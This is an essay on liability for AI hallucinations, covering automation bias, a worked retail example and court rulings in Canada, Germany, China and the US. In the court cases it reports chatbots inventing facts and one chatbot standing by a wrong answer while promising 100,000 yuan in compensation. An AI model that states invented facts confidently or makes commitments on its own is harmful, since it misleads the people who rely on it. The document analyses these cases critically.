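People tend to accept the output of an automated system without checking it properly, a habit known as automation bias. Language models may encourage it, because their false answers are as fluent as their true ones. When members of the public used leading models to work through ten medical scenarios, they identified the right conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that errors can arise from the interaction as well as from the model. For example, a model that can identify a condition from a full description may miss it if the user leaves out a symptom.

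A randomized trial with 127 law students, described by LLRX, suggests that the choice of tool can matter more than whether a person is involved. Students who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, produced about as many hallucinations as students who had no AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval did better legal analysis but introduced hallucinations. Students in both AI groups could check the output, but this evidently did not make up for o1-preview's lack of retrieved documents.

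Reviewers also need time. Magesh and colleagues point out that a lawyer who verifies every statement and citation loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), which examines overconfident legal AI and students' over-reliance on it, argues that a generic requirement to keep a "human in the loop" is not enough.

Nobody has a good general figure for the share of errors that reviewers catch. Most experiments in Blanchard and colleagues' review measured whether people relied on an answer, and few measured whether they doubted or checked it first. Direct studies of companies' own chatbots are rare, so it is unclear whether customers trust an answer more when it appears under a familiar brand.

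### A customer-service example

Suppose a furniture retailer uses an assistant to draft replies to 10,000 questions a month. The drafts have an error rate of 3%, and employees who read them before sending catch half of the errors. All the figures in this example are invented. The number of wrong answers that reach customers is

10,000 × 0.03 × (1 − 0.5) = 150 a month.

| Invented figure | Who can change it | How |
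|---|---|---|
| 10,000 questions | The retailer | Limit the assistant to certain subjects and send other questions to staff |
| 3% of drafts wrong | The developer | Train the model to know more, read documents better or abstain more reliably |
| 3% of drafts wrong | The retailer | Choose another model, correct outdated documents, improve the search or allow abstention |
| Half of errors caught | The retailer | Give reviewers more time, show them the source or add an automatic check |
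| 150 wrong answers sent | Customers, to a limited extent | Check the answer before acting on it, if the reply links to the relevant policy |

The retailer could reduce errors by narrowing the assistant's task. If 2,000 of the questions concerned warranties and the assistant got 9% of those wrong, they would account for 180 of the 300 wrong drafts. If employees answered those questions instead, the assistant would produce 120 wrong drafts, and 60 would get past review. It would still handle 80% of the questions while sending 60% fewer wrong answers, although the employees would make some mistakes of their own.

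If the developer instead released a model with half the error rate, 150 drafts would be wrong, and 75 would reach customers if reviewers stayed equally alert. But if reviewers saw fewer errors, began to trust the drafts and caught only a third of the mistakes, 100 wrong answers would get through. Customers would then see a third fewer errors, even though the model made half as many.

Catching half of the errors could also be expensive. At two minutes a draft, reading all 10,000 would take about 333 hours a month, roughly the work of two full-time employees. The retailer might prefer to inspect a sample of replies after sending them, which would help it estimate the error rate but would not protect customers who had already received wrong answers.

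### What a deployer cannot change or find out

A deployer that uses a closed model through the developer's service cannot undo the training that made the model guess. It can ask the model to abstain, but models follow such instructions only partly. With an open model, a deployer can download the model and train it further, which means taking on part of the developer's work. Demir trained Qwen3-8B for about 90 minutes on a single graphics card to answer and abstain like a decision model.

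Deployers may also have to choose a product without knowing how often it errs. Magesh and colleagues found that the legal AI companies had published no benchmark results, although bar associations expect lawyers to understand the risks of the tools they use. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, so a law firm that used it depended on decisions by both OpenAI and Thomson Reuters. Answers changed during the study, particularly those from Lexis+ AI, and the researchers could not tell whether the underlying model or the vendor's software was responsible. LexisNexis later moved from promising no hallucinations to promising fewer, according to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, but law firms cannot work out from that promise how many errors to expect.

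Public benchmarks can help a deployer compare models, but they do not cover a shop's warranty terms. The retailer can measure its own error rate by having someone carefully check a random sample of drafts. If 15 out of 500 were wrong, its best estimate would be 3%, and the true rate would probably lie between about 2% and 5%, or 200 to 500 wrong drafts a month. The retailer would have to repeat the check whenever the developer changed the model, which it could do promptly only if the developer announced the change.

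## Arguments for holding developers, deployers or users responsible

Suppose the furniture retailer's AI assistant drafts a reply saying that a sofa frame has a ten-year guarantee, when the real term is two years. An employee approves the draft, and the customer buys the sofa partly because of the guarantee. The frame breaks in the third year, and the repair costs $400. The developer, the retailer, the employee and the customer all contributed to that loss.

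Being responsible for a harm can mean deserving blame for it or owing compensation. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between accountable parties, who step forward to answer for a harm, and liable parties, who compensate the victim. These are often the same people, but a rule can also require someone to pay without any finding that they did something wrong.

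### Four grounds for responsibility

People usually assign responsibility to whoever caused an error, could have foreseen it, could have prevented it most cheaply, or profits from the activity that produced it.

Causation and foresight matter mainly for blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility require that a person had some control over the outcome, could consider the consequences and was free to choose. Causation seldom singles out one party, because most harms have several causes. The customer would not have lost $400 if any one of the four had acted differently.

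One argument for liability is that it can prevent future harm. Economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the "least-cost avoider". Making that party pay for the harm gives it a reason to take precautions. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, warns that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability is likely to spend too little on prevention.

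The argument from profit holds that, in fairness, those who gain from an activity should bear its losses. If a company keeps the gains while strangers bear the losses, the activity also looks cheaper than it is. But developers, deployers and users all gain something, so the argument is better for excluding people who gain nothing than for choosing among those who do.

| Ground | Developer | Retailer | Employee and customer |
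|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the error | Trained a model that answers when it lacks a fact | Gave the model warranty questions and chose its documents | The employee approved the draft; the customer relied on it |
| Could foresee it | Knew that the model invents facts, but not that it would misstate this guarantee | Knew what a wrong guarantee could cost, but perhaps not how often the model errs | Had perhaps seen a general warning |
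| Could prevent it cheaply | Can reduce guessing for all deployers at once | Can supply the current terms or send such questions to staff | Can compare one answer with the written policy |
| Profits from the activity | Charges for the model | Saves on staff and sells the sofa | The employee gains little; the customer gets a quicker reply |

### The case for holding developers responsible

Developers control the training and decide which test scores to pursue. They also know about the problem, since OpenAI has published an explanation of how training and scoring lead to hallucinations. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley noted that developers were already testing models for hallucinations that falsely accuse people of serious misconduct. A company that tests for a kind of error before release can't easily claim that the error was unforeseeable.

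Developers may also be able to guard against errors with the least effort. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* argues that designing a product to guard against users' mistakes is often efficient, because the company makes the change once and spares all users constant care. If ten million people each spent a minute a week checking a chatbot's answers, the checks would take about 8.7 million hours a year. A change in training that made a tenth of the checks unnecessary would save about 870,000 hours a year.

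*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses tend to identify developers as the least-cost avoiders, meaning those who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. In those analyses, the operator of an AI system can do less to prevent harm as the system becomes more autonomous or as the developer's knowledge advantage grows. A retailer using a model can likewise do less to prevent harm if its supplier has never told it how often the model errs.

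The main objection to holding developers responsible is that they do not know what each answer will be used for. The same model may write questions for a pub quiz and draft replies for a pharmacy, which call for different amounts of caution. Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* argues that a securities firm using a generic model is far better placed than the developer to prevent breaches of securities law, partly because it has a compliance team. The same reasoning applies to the sofa, because the developer has probably never seen the retailer's warranty terms. The argument is weaker for an invented court case, which a developer can recognize as a failure without knowing anything about the law firm.

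Blaming developers for what they publish could also discourage them from publishing. A court or regulator can reduce this risk by asking what a competent developer should have known, whether or not the company wrote it down. A company would then gain nothing by avoiding the study of its model's errors.

### The case for holding deployers responsible

Deployers choose the task and know what harm a mistake could do. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most questions about safety make no sense until someone specifies where and how a model will be used. They give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like any other message about a deadline, and the model has no information about where the link leads, so it could refuse all such requests only by refusing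 to write ordinary emails too.

However, this argument is about misuse and only partly applies to hallucinations. Whether an email is malicious depends on outside facts that the model doesn't have, but a claim that a nonexistent ten-year guarantee exists is false in any context, although the harm it does depends on who relies on it. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude overreliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice from their argument, and say that studying the models makes sense for that problem. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment. That seems right for hallucinations, since training affects how often a model guesses and the deployer decides which guesses can hurt someone.

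*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) points out that the deployer, as the company in contact with the user, may also lack the knowledge, technical capacity or power to offer a remedy. A developer cannot retrain a large model after every complaint. The paper therefore recommends joint liability, which would encourage the two companies to work together on corrections. If a deployer has adapted an open model to a specific purpose, the paper recommends holding the deployer liable first.

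A deployer may be able to prevent harm from a model it cannot repair. A retailer, for example, cannot change how the model behind its assistant was trained, but it can stop the assistant from answering warranty questions. This gives the deployer some responsibility even for errors that originate in pretraining, as long as it knew or could have found out that the model makes them.

### The case for holding users responsible

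The argument for holding users responsible is that they decide whether to act on an answer, and most chatbots warn them that it may be wrong. A person with one question can sometimes check the answer in seconds. The argument is strongest for professionals such as lawyers, who have access to legal databases and are paid partly to know whether the cases they cite exist.

Checking answers can take away much of the benefit of using the product, though, and general warnings seem to do little. It would also be awkward for the retailer to offer its assistant as a source of answers and then blame the customer for believing one. The customer may not know that a model drafted the reply.

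Some people harmed by AI errors never used the product. Haber (2026), in *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, describes how professionals have included AI-fabricated citations in government reports, academic papers and legal filings that other people rely on. Those readers do not see the warning on the chatbot's screen. Holding the professional responsible may protect them, but telling readers to check the citations themselves gives them a job that someone else should have done.

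An employee who reviews AI output is in a more difficult position because they may be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, called such a person a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

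One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped warning of a stall. When a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to bring back the problem. Many American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish acknowledges those mistakes but argues that automation had left the crew out of practice and then required them to take over in an emergency.

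The employee who approved the sofa reply could easily become a moral crumple zone. That person had about two minutes for each draft and no say in the choice of model, but may appear in the company's records as the one who made the mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar imbalance, in which a supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to liability but the designer of a faulty retrieval system is not.

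The idea applies much less well to a lawyer who cites an invented case. The pilots had confusing instruments and under five minutes to act, whereas the lawyer may have had days and could have looked up the case. Elish also notes that operators do not always get the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Her argument is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

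### Blaming the computer

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability for computer systems. The first is that many people contribute to a system, so it is hard to say who caused a failure. The others are that programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer itself, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. A 2022 paper by Cooper, Nissenbaum and two colleagues applies these barriers to machine learning.

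She objected to blaming the computer because once people have an explanation, they stop looking and underestimate what other people did. She compared it to blaming a bullet for a shooting. The bullet helped cause the death, but it had no intentions and cannot be held accountable. Untangled's *AI isn't “hallucinating.” We are* applies this argument to chatbots and quotes her description of the computer as a "stopgap" for whoever should be accountable.

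A language model is easier to mistake for a responsible party than a bullet is, because it writes fluently in the first person. Air Canada argued, unsuccessfully, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. But it is fine to say that a model caused an error if the aim is to find out how, and evasive only if the inquiry ends there. Anthropic's researchers looked inside Claude to see why it answered a question it should have declined, and their findings pointed to its training.

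The problem of many hands also applies, since the retailer's assistant may combine one company's model with another's search software and the retailer's own documents. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through such a chain as a solvable technical problem. Records of which documents the model received and who approved the answer would help. If the records showed that the model never received the current warranty terms, the retailer would know to check its search software or documents before blaming the employee.

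### Whether "unavoidable" is an excuse

Companies can use both explanations of hallucination as excuses. They can call an invented fact a defect that they will fix, or attribute it to the system's design and say that some errors are inherent in the technology. Cooper and colleagues observe that a company can switch between the two. If critics don't accept that an individual error was a bug, the company can reply that the system is performing within its expected error rate.

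Their example is an imaginary system that detects tumors with 94% accuracy. If it performs as promised, its developers can say that they expected each missed tumor as part of the overall error rate. But people chose the data and the model, and decided that 94% was accurate enough to use. The error rate is partly a result of those choices, so it cannot excuse the people who made them.

The claim that errors are unavoidable is also usually too strong for language models. The mathematical results do not show that a product must answer every question. Developers and deployers can reduce false statements by having it abstain more often, but they have to choose how many correct answers to give up in exchange.

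If nobody could reduce the errors any further, there would be no duty to eliminate them, but the duties to warn people and restrict the product's use would be stronger. A drug company that cannot remove a side effect from a medicine deserves no blame for failing to remove it, but must still tell doctors about it and avoid selling the drug for patients whom it would harm more than help. General warnings seem to have little effect, so restricting use is probably the more important duty for hallucinations.

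Somebody also has to bear the remaining losses. Cooper and colleagues favor strict liability for those best placed to prevent harm, who would have to pay for it even if they were not at fault. This shifts the cost of bad luck away from victims.

### Accidents that a system's structure makes normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a well-known theory of unavoidable failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal* that the accident resulted from four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the plant's staff could easily have handled any one of the four. Together they misled the operators, who followed their training and made the situation worse.

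Perrow attributes such accidents to complexity, which means that a system's parts can interact in ways nobody anticipated, and tight coupling, which means that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways. Nuclear plants have both features, so he considers an occasional accident "normal" for them, meaning that their structure makes it inevitable even if it is rare.

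Unlike what Perrow calls a normal accident, an ordinary hallucination is a common and expected kind of error, and a single model can produce one without any other part failing. It looks more like what Perrow calls a component failure, which is preventable and far more frequent than a normal accident. *Machine Failing* (2024) makes a similar distinction about a Gulf War case in which a Patriot missile defense system failed to stop a missile that killed 28 soldiers. Specialists already understood the software error and had written a patch, so the accident was not "normal" in Perrow's sense.

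*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that treating a language model as a single component hides the many components, inputs and human decisions that went into it. This fairly describes how companies build models, but it does not show that an invented guarantee came from an unforeseen interaction among these factors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to an AI deployment needs to identify the relevant interactions.

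The theory fits better when companies connect models to other systems. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) described the AI models of the time as complex but not tightly coupled, and expected the coupling to increase. If the retailer let its assistant update customer records, and a second program approved repairs based on those records, the assistant could record the false guarantee and the retailer might order free repairs for hundreds of customers before anyone noticed. Bianchi and colleagues suggested loosening the coupling with a confirmation screen, which gives a person a chance to stop the action.

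Many products also depend on the same few models. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that this dependence risks cascading effects, because a weakness in one model can appear in many fields at once.

Even where Perrow's theory applies, it does not excuse the people who run a system. He concluded that society should abandon, sharply scale back or redesign some systems with catastrophic potential. He also observed that investigations tend to blame operators first, because a company can then retrain or replace them without changing the system. A furniture retailer's assistant has nothing like a reactor's potential for disaster, but the retailer can also abandon it, scale it back or redesign it.

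### Whether every foreseeable error is culpable

The fact that an error was foreseeable is not enough to show that someone is to blame for it. Untangled quotes Nissenbaum's summary of the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame. A person is reckless if they foresee a likely harm and do nothing to prevent it, and negligent if they carelessly fail to consider a probable harm. In both cases, they are at fault because they did not take enough care. Someone who foresees a harm and takes every reasonable precaution is neither reckless nor negligent, even if the harm still occurs.

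One way to decide what is reasonable is to compare costs. According to Lawfare, the theory behind product liability treats precautions as optimal when the damage they avert justifies their cost. In the invented retailer example, 2,000 of the 10,000 drafts each month concern warranties, and these contain 180 of the 300 errors. Reading a draft takes two minutes, and reviewers catch half of the errors they read. Suppose also that an employee costs $30 an hour and that a wrong answer costs a customer $50 on average.

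| Drafts that employees read | Cost of reading them | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 about warranties | $2,000 | 90 | about $22 |
| 8,000 about other subjects | $8,000 | 60 | about $133 |

On these figures, reasonable care includes reading the warranty drafts but not the others. Customers would still receive 210 wrong answers a month, 90 about warranties and 120 about other subjects. The retailer could predict that total quite accurately without being negligent about any of those answers. If it had saved $2,000 by sending the warranty drafts unread, it would have been negligent in the sofa case. It could also be negligent about some of the other wrong answers if it skipped a cheaper precaution, such as correcting an outdated document.

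The same test applies to developers. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on GPT-5 removed far more wrong answers than correct ones, but the model has to run three times for each question, twice to answer and once to compare the answers. Leaving out the check would be hard to defend in a product that answers questions about drug doses, but reasonable in one that suggests names for a cat. A developer that sells one model for both uses could at least offer the check and publish the error rates with and without it.

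Under a negligence rule, customers bear the cost of the remaining 210 errors, which is $10,500 a month at $50 each, whereas strict liability would make the retailer pay it. The retailer still would not read the other 8,000 drafts, because that would cost $8,000 and avoid only $3,000 in losses. But it would have to count the $10,500 as part of the cost of using the assistant, and might go back to human staff. Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, offers a qualified defense of negligence as the basis for foundation model developers' liability. The choice between negligence and strict liability depends partly on whether one thinks customers should pay for the errors of a system that someone else chose and ran with care.

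### Treating an AI system as its deployer's agent

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI system as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company is bound by contracts its human employees sign in its name, and it is responsible for the mistakes of people it hires to write summaries. They think that excusing the company when it uses AI instead would reward it for replacing people with a less reliable system.

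Writers responding to a German ruling that Google was liable for its AI search summaries cite tests that found mistakes in about 10% of them. From this, they estimate that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second. The estimate assumes that all five trillion Google searches a year show a summary, so the real number is probably lower. The writers accept that liability could make some products unprofitable, including AI lawyers and doctors, and say "we're OK with this outcome."

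The rule would help the sofa's buyer, who would not need to know which company trained the model or why it guessed. The retailer could not blame its software or the employee, and it would have a reason to measure its error rate. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin, who make the related point that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

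However, the comparison with human agents does not settle how much care the law should require. A contract can bind a company even if its employee was careful, whereas a doctor who gives wrong advice commits malpractice only if the advice fell below a professional standard. Schneier and Sanders use both examples. Their rule identifies who is responsible for an AI system, but does not specify whether that party is liable for every error or only for careless ones. Desai and Riedl (2026) question imposing rules for humans on software. They argue that modern software engineering addresses several of the same concerns differently, and arguably better than the law does when it disciplines human agents.

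It can also be unclear whose agent an AI system is. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* asks whether an AI that acts for a user is an extension of that user's will or works for the company that made it. Schneier and Sanders discuss shopping agents planned by Visa and OpenAI, and ask whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer did not want. But if the customer counts as the agent's deployer, their rule could make her responsible for the purchase.

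The largest gap concerns developers. Google both develops and deploys the model behind its summaries, so making Google pay gives it a reason to improve the model's training as well as the product. The retailer bought its model from a separate developer, and Schneier and Sanders do not discuss whether it could recover any of the $400 from that developer. If it could not, the developer would lose money from its model's guesses only when deployers switched to a competitor, and they are unlikely to switch if they do not know how often each model errs.

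## How courts have decided who answers for false output

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The reply also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. When Air Canada refused to refund the difference, Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes online.

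In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, which the tribunal understood as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following the link in the chatbot's reply. The tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

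Air Canada was the only defendant, and it told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a language model at all. The tribunal's reasoning would still apply to one, because it depended on whose website gave the answer, regardless of how the program produced it. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

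### A clinic's chatbot in Germany

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers beauty treatments such as Botox. Its website had a chatbot that answered questions and, according to *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026), scheduled appointments. In April 2025, someone asked the chatbot whether the company's two directors, "Dr Rick" and "Dr Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered to book an appointment, according to the text of the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued. Both men are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification.

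Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and later brought it back with neutral answers to such questions. It admitted the error but refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat it. In court, it argued that the AI worked largely on its own. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that this argument failed because the company could give the chatbot instructions and filter its answers for keywords, which was enough influence for the answers to count as the company's own conduct. The court also held that an AI system is not a "third party" whose actions a company merely makes possible. Aesthetify's repair supports the court's reasoning because it showed that the company could change the answers.

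DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. The furniture retailer would then be responsible for the invented sofa guarantee, especially because an employee had approved it. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the German ruling in June as not final, with permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

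### Claims for damages against chatbot companies

Two people who sued the companies behind general chatbots did worse than Moffatt. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* recounts that in 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. The summary falsely described the complaint as accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the judge decided *Walters v. OpenAI* in the company's favor without a trial.

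The judge rejected Walters's claim on several separate grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because OpenAI warned users about errors and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it. OpenAI had also taken care, by working to reduce false output and warning people that some would remain. Finally, Walters had suffered no actual loss. Because the claim failed on all these grounds, the ruling does not establish that warnings alone would protect a developer whose chatbot's false output led to someone losing a job.

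Walters argued that a careful company would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. The judge replied that this would put OpenAI at fault simply for operating ChatGPT, whatever precautions it took. But the judge did not examine whether OpenAI could have reduced the error rate by rewarding ChatGPT for declining to answer when unsure. A later plaintiff with evidence of a cheap and effective precaution would have a stronger argument than Walters.

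The Hangzhou Internet Court in China also looked for fault. According to Cai, a chatbot gave a student wrong information about a university campus. When the student corrected it, the chatbot stood by its answer and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if the answer was wrong. The student sued for compensation based on that promise and lost.

The court held that an AI system is not a legal person, so the chatbot's unprompted promise did not bind its provider. It classed the chatbot as a service, so the provider was liable only if at fault, rather than strictly liable as it would be for a product. The EU's new product liability rules do treat software as a product. The court found the provider was not at fault because it had warned of the chatbot's limitations and had safeguards against hallucination. The court also found that the student had not shown any actual harm.

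Air Canada had tried to avoid responsibility with a similar idea about legal personhood. Both outcomes make sense if the question is what the company owed its customer. An airline's customers reasonably expect its website to describe its fares correctly. Someone who asks about a campus has no such reason to expect a large payment for a wrong answer, and would hardly be entitled to one if an information desk clerk had made the same promise.

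Cai concludes that courts increasingly hold AI providers responsible for managing the risks of hallucination. The Hangzhou ruling partly fits that description, since the company won by showing that it had managed the risk, without having to show that its chatbot never made things up.

### The Munich injunction against Google

On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, ordered Google to stop repeating false claims from its AI Overviews about a publishing house and its subsidiary (case 26 O 869/26). On 20 January, a search for the publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an Overview that began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. It listed supposed signs of the scam, such as subscription traps and frequent name changes, and gave advice for customers. The publishers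 had no connection with the companies the summary linked them to.

The publishers' lawyer complained by email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A later version of the Overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

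Google argued that it only ran a search engine. German law distinguishes a direct interferer, whose own conduct violates someone's rights, from an indirect interferer, who contributes to someone else's violation. Courts had long treated search engines as indirect interferers, liable only if they failed to act after someone told them of an obvious violation. Google said that the Overview only presented other people's information and that the publishers' complaints had not shown an obvious violation. It also cited bad customer reviews to support some of the Overview's claims.

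The court decided that the Overviews were Google's own statements. Search results show links and short extracts, whereas the Overviews answered the question in their own words, arranged the material under new headings and gave advice. Above all, they contained claims that were in none of the linked pages. The first source listed, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publishers. Google had chosen to offer the AI system and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it was responsible for the results.

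This reasoning makes the difference between copying a falsehood and inventing one legally important. If Google had only linked to a website that accused the publishers of fraud, the publishers could have sued that website. But no website had made the central claims. The court observed that if Google had to remove only obvious violations, people harmed by less obvious inventions would have nobody to sue.

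#### Why the search-engine rules did not apply

Google relied on two decisions by the Federal Court of Justice. In 2018, that court had held that search engines do not have to check pages before listing them. It reasoned that the internet would be unusable without search engines, and that a search company normally cannot investigate what pages say because it has no contact with their authors. The Munich court found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because people can navigate the internet with ordinary links, and Google can compare its own summary with the pages it is based on without contacting anyone.

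In the other decision, from 2013, the Federal Court of Justice held Google responsible in principle for the search terms its autocomplete suggests, but only once Google knew of a possible violation. The Munich court distinguished a suggested question from an Overview, which gives an answer.

The court did not decide whether Google's duty to check an Overview begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. But it refused to limit that duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this refusal could matter more to search companies than the finding about Google's own statements. If other courts agree, a company that receives a specific complaint will have to investigate it even if the error is hard to see.

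#### Why users' ability to check did not help Google

Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI output blindly and can check it by following the links. The court accepted that users might be able to do this, but held that a speaker is normally still responsible even if listeners could have discovered the truth. German press law protects people against false front-page headlines, even if the article inside corrects them, because many readers see only the front page. An Overview is likewise complete in itself, and the court found nothing in it to suggest that it might be unreliable. The court added that Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

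A better warning might therefore have changed this part of the reasoning. TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* reports that Overviews now end with a note in small gray type that AI responses may include mistakes. The judgment does not make clear whether the note was there in January. The firm doubts that the note would be enough and suggests a prominent notice at the beginning. Such a notice might improve Google's legal position more than readers' understanding, since experiments on general warnings give little reason to think it would make many people check the summaries.

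#### Opinions, facts and the risk of repetition

According to PPC Land, a news site about online marketing, the court classed the statement that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion. German law usually protects opinions, even poorly founded ones, but this one lost its protection because it depended on the invented connection to other companies. The court also gave it less weight because an algorithm had generated it and it did not express anyone's conviction.

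Google had to prove that most of the factual claims were true, and the customer reviews did not prove this. Customers had complained about service and orders, not about unknowingly taking out subscriptions. The publishers lost on two points. One was a claim about working with a debt collector, which the court considered too mild to shift the burden of proof to Google and which the publishers had not disproved. The other was a statement that did not appear in either Overview. The court ordered Google to pay 80% of the court fees.

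Google also argued that no injunction was needed because the disputed text had disappeared after an update. The court disagreed because nobody could reliably rule out that the algorithms in use would produce the text again. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that switching off one answer was therefore not enough. Google's system writes a new summary for each search, so an error can't be corrected once, as it can in a printed article.

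#### The appeal

Google described the error differently, saying the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way AI Overviews work, according to a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*. That is close to the defect explanation. This particular confusion may well have been unusual, but audits have found inaccurate Overviews often enough that Google must expect some false claims about companies.

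Google told The Decoder that it planned to appeal. It had one month to do so, and TCI Rechtsanwälte wrote that it was not known whether Google had appealed. Nobody had reported an appeal decision by early December 2026. The injunction is provisional in any case, and a court would have to examine the dispute again in ordinary proceedings unless Google accepts the order as final.

### Other German rulings on AI answers

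Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) dismissed a trademark case about Google's AI answers. A company in a perfume and cosmetics group objected that, when users asked for "scent twins" of its brands, Google's AI listed cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers. To infringe an EU trademark, a company has to use it in its own commercial communication. The court held that Google had not done so, because it did not steer the content and users would not mistake the answers for Google's own advertising.

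SKW Schwarz argues that the Berlin and Munich judgments can coexist, which is more convincing than The Decoder's description of them as opposite conclusions. The answers in the Berlin case largely repeated what was in the search results, with a link for each statement, and the dispute did not depend on an invented fact. The courts also applied different laws, and a company can publish its own statement without using the trademarks in it to sell anything.

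Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that if every generated answer counts as the provider's own statement, companies may restrict answers too much. TCI Rechtsanwälte, which broadly supports the Munich ruling, sees the same danger. A search engine could avoid most legal claims by abstaining from negative statements about companies, but then it could not tell someone that a suspicious email was a phishing attempt.

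Other German courts have taken positions closer to the Munich court's. In September 2025, LG Hamburg (2025) issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok posted a false claim that taxpayers fund Campact, an association that runs political campaigns (heise online, *LG Hamburg*). The post came from Grok's own account on X, which made it harder to present as someone else's content. The same month, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could in principle break competition law, but dismissed the case because the summary was not false.

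In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees the Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm decisions as converging on the view that a company is responsible for its AI system's output. The trend is fairly clear, but its legal basis is still weak because the Munich and Hamburg orders are preliminary, the Frankfurt plaintiff lost, and the Federal Court of Justice may yet overturn the Hamm judgment.

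### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Courts have placed responsibility most firmly on users when those users were lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the output was yes. He said he had not realized the program could make up cases. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers have to make sure their filings are accurate. He counted it heavily against the two that they had stood by the cases after the other side and the court questioned them.

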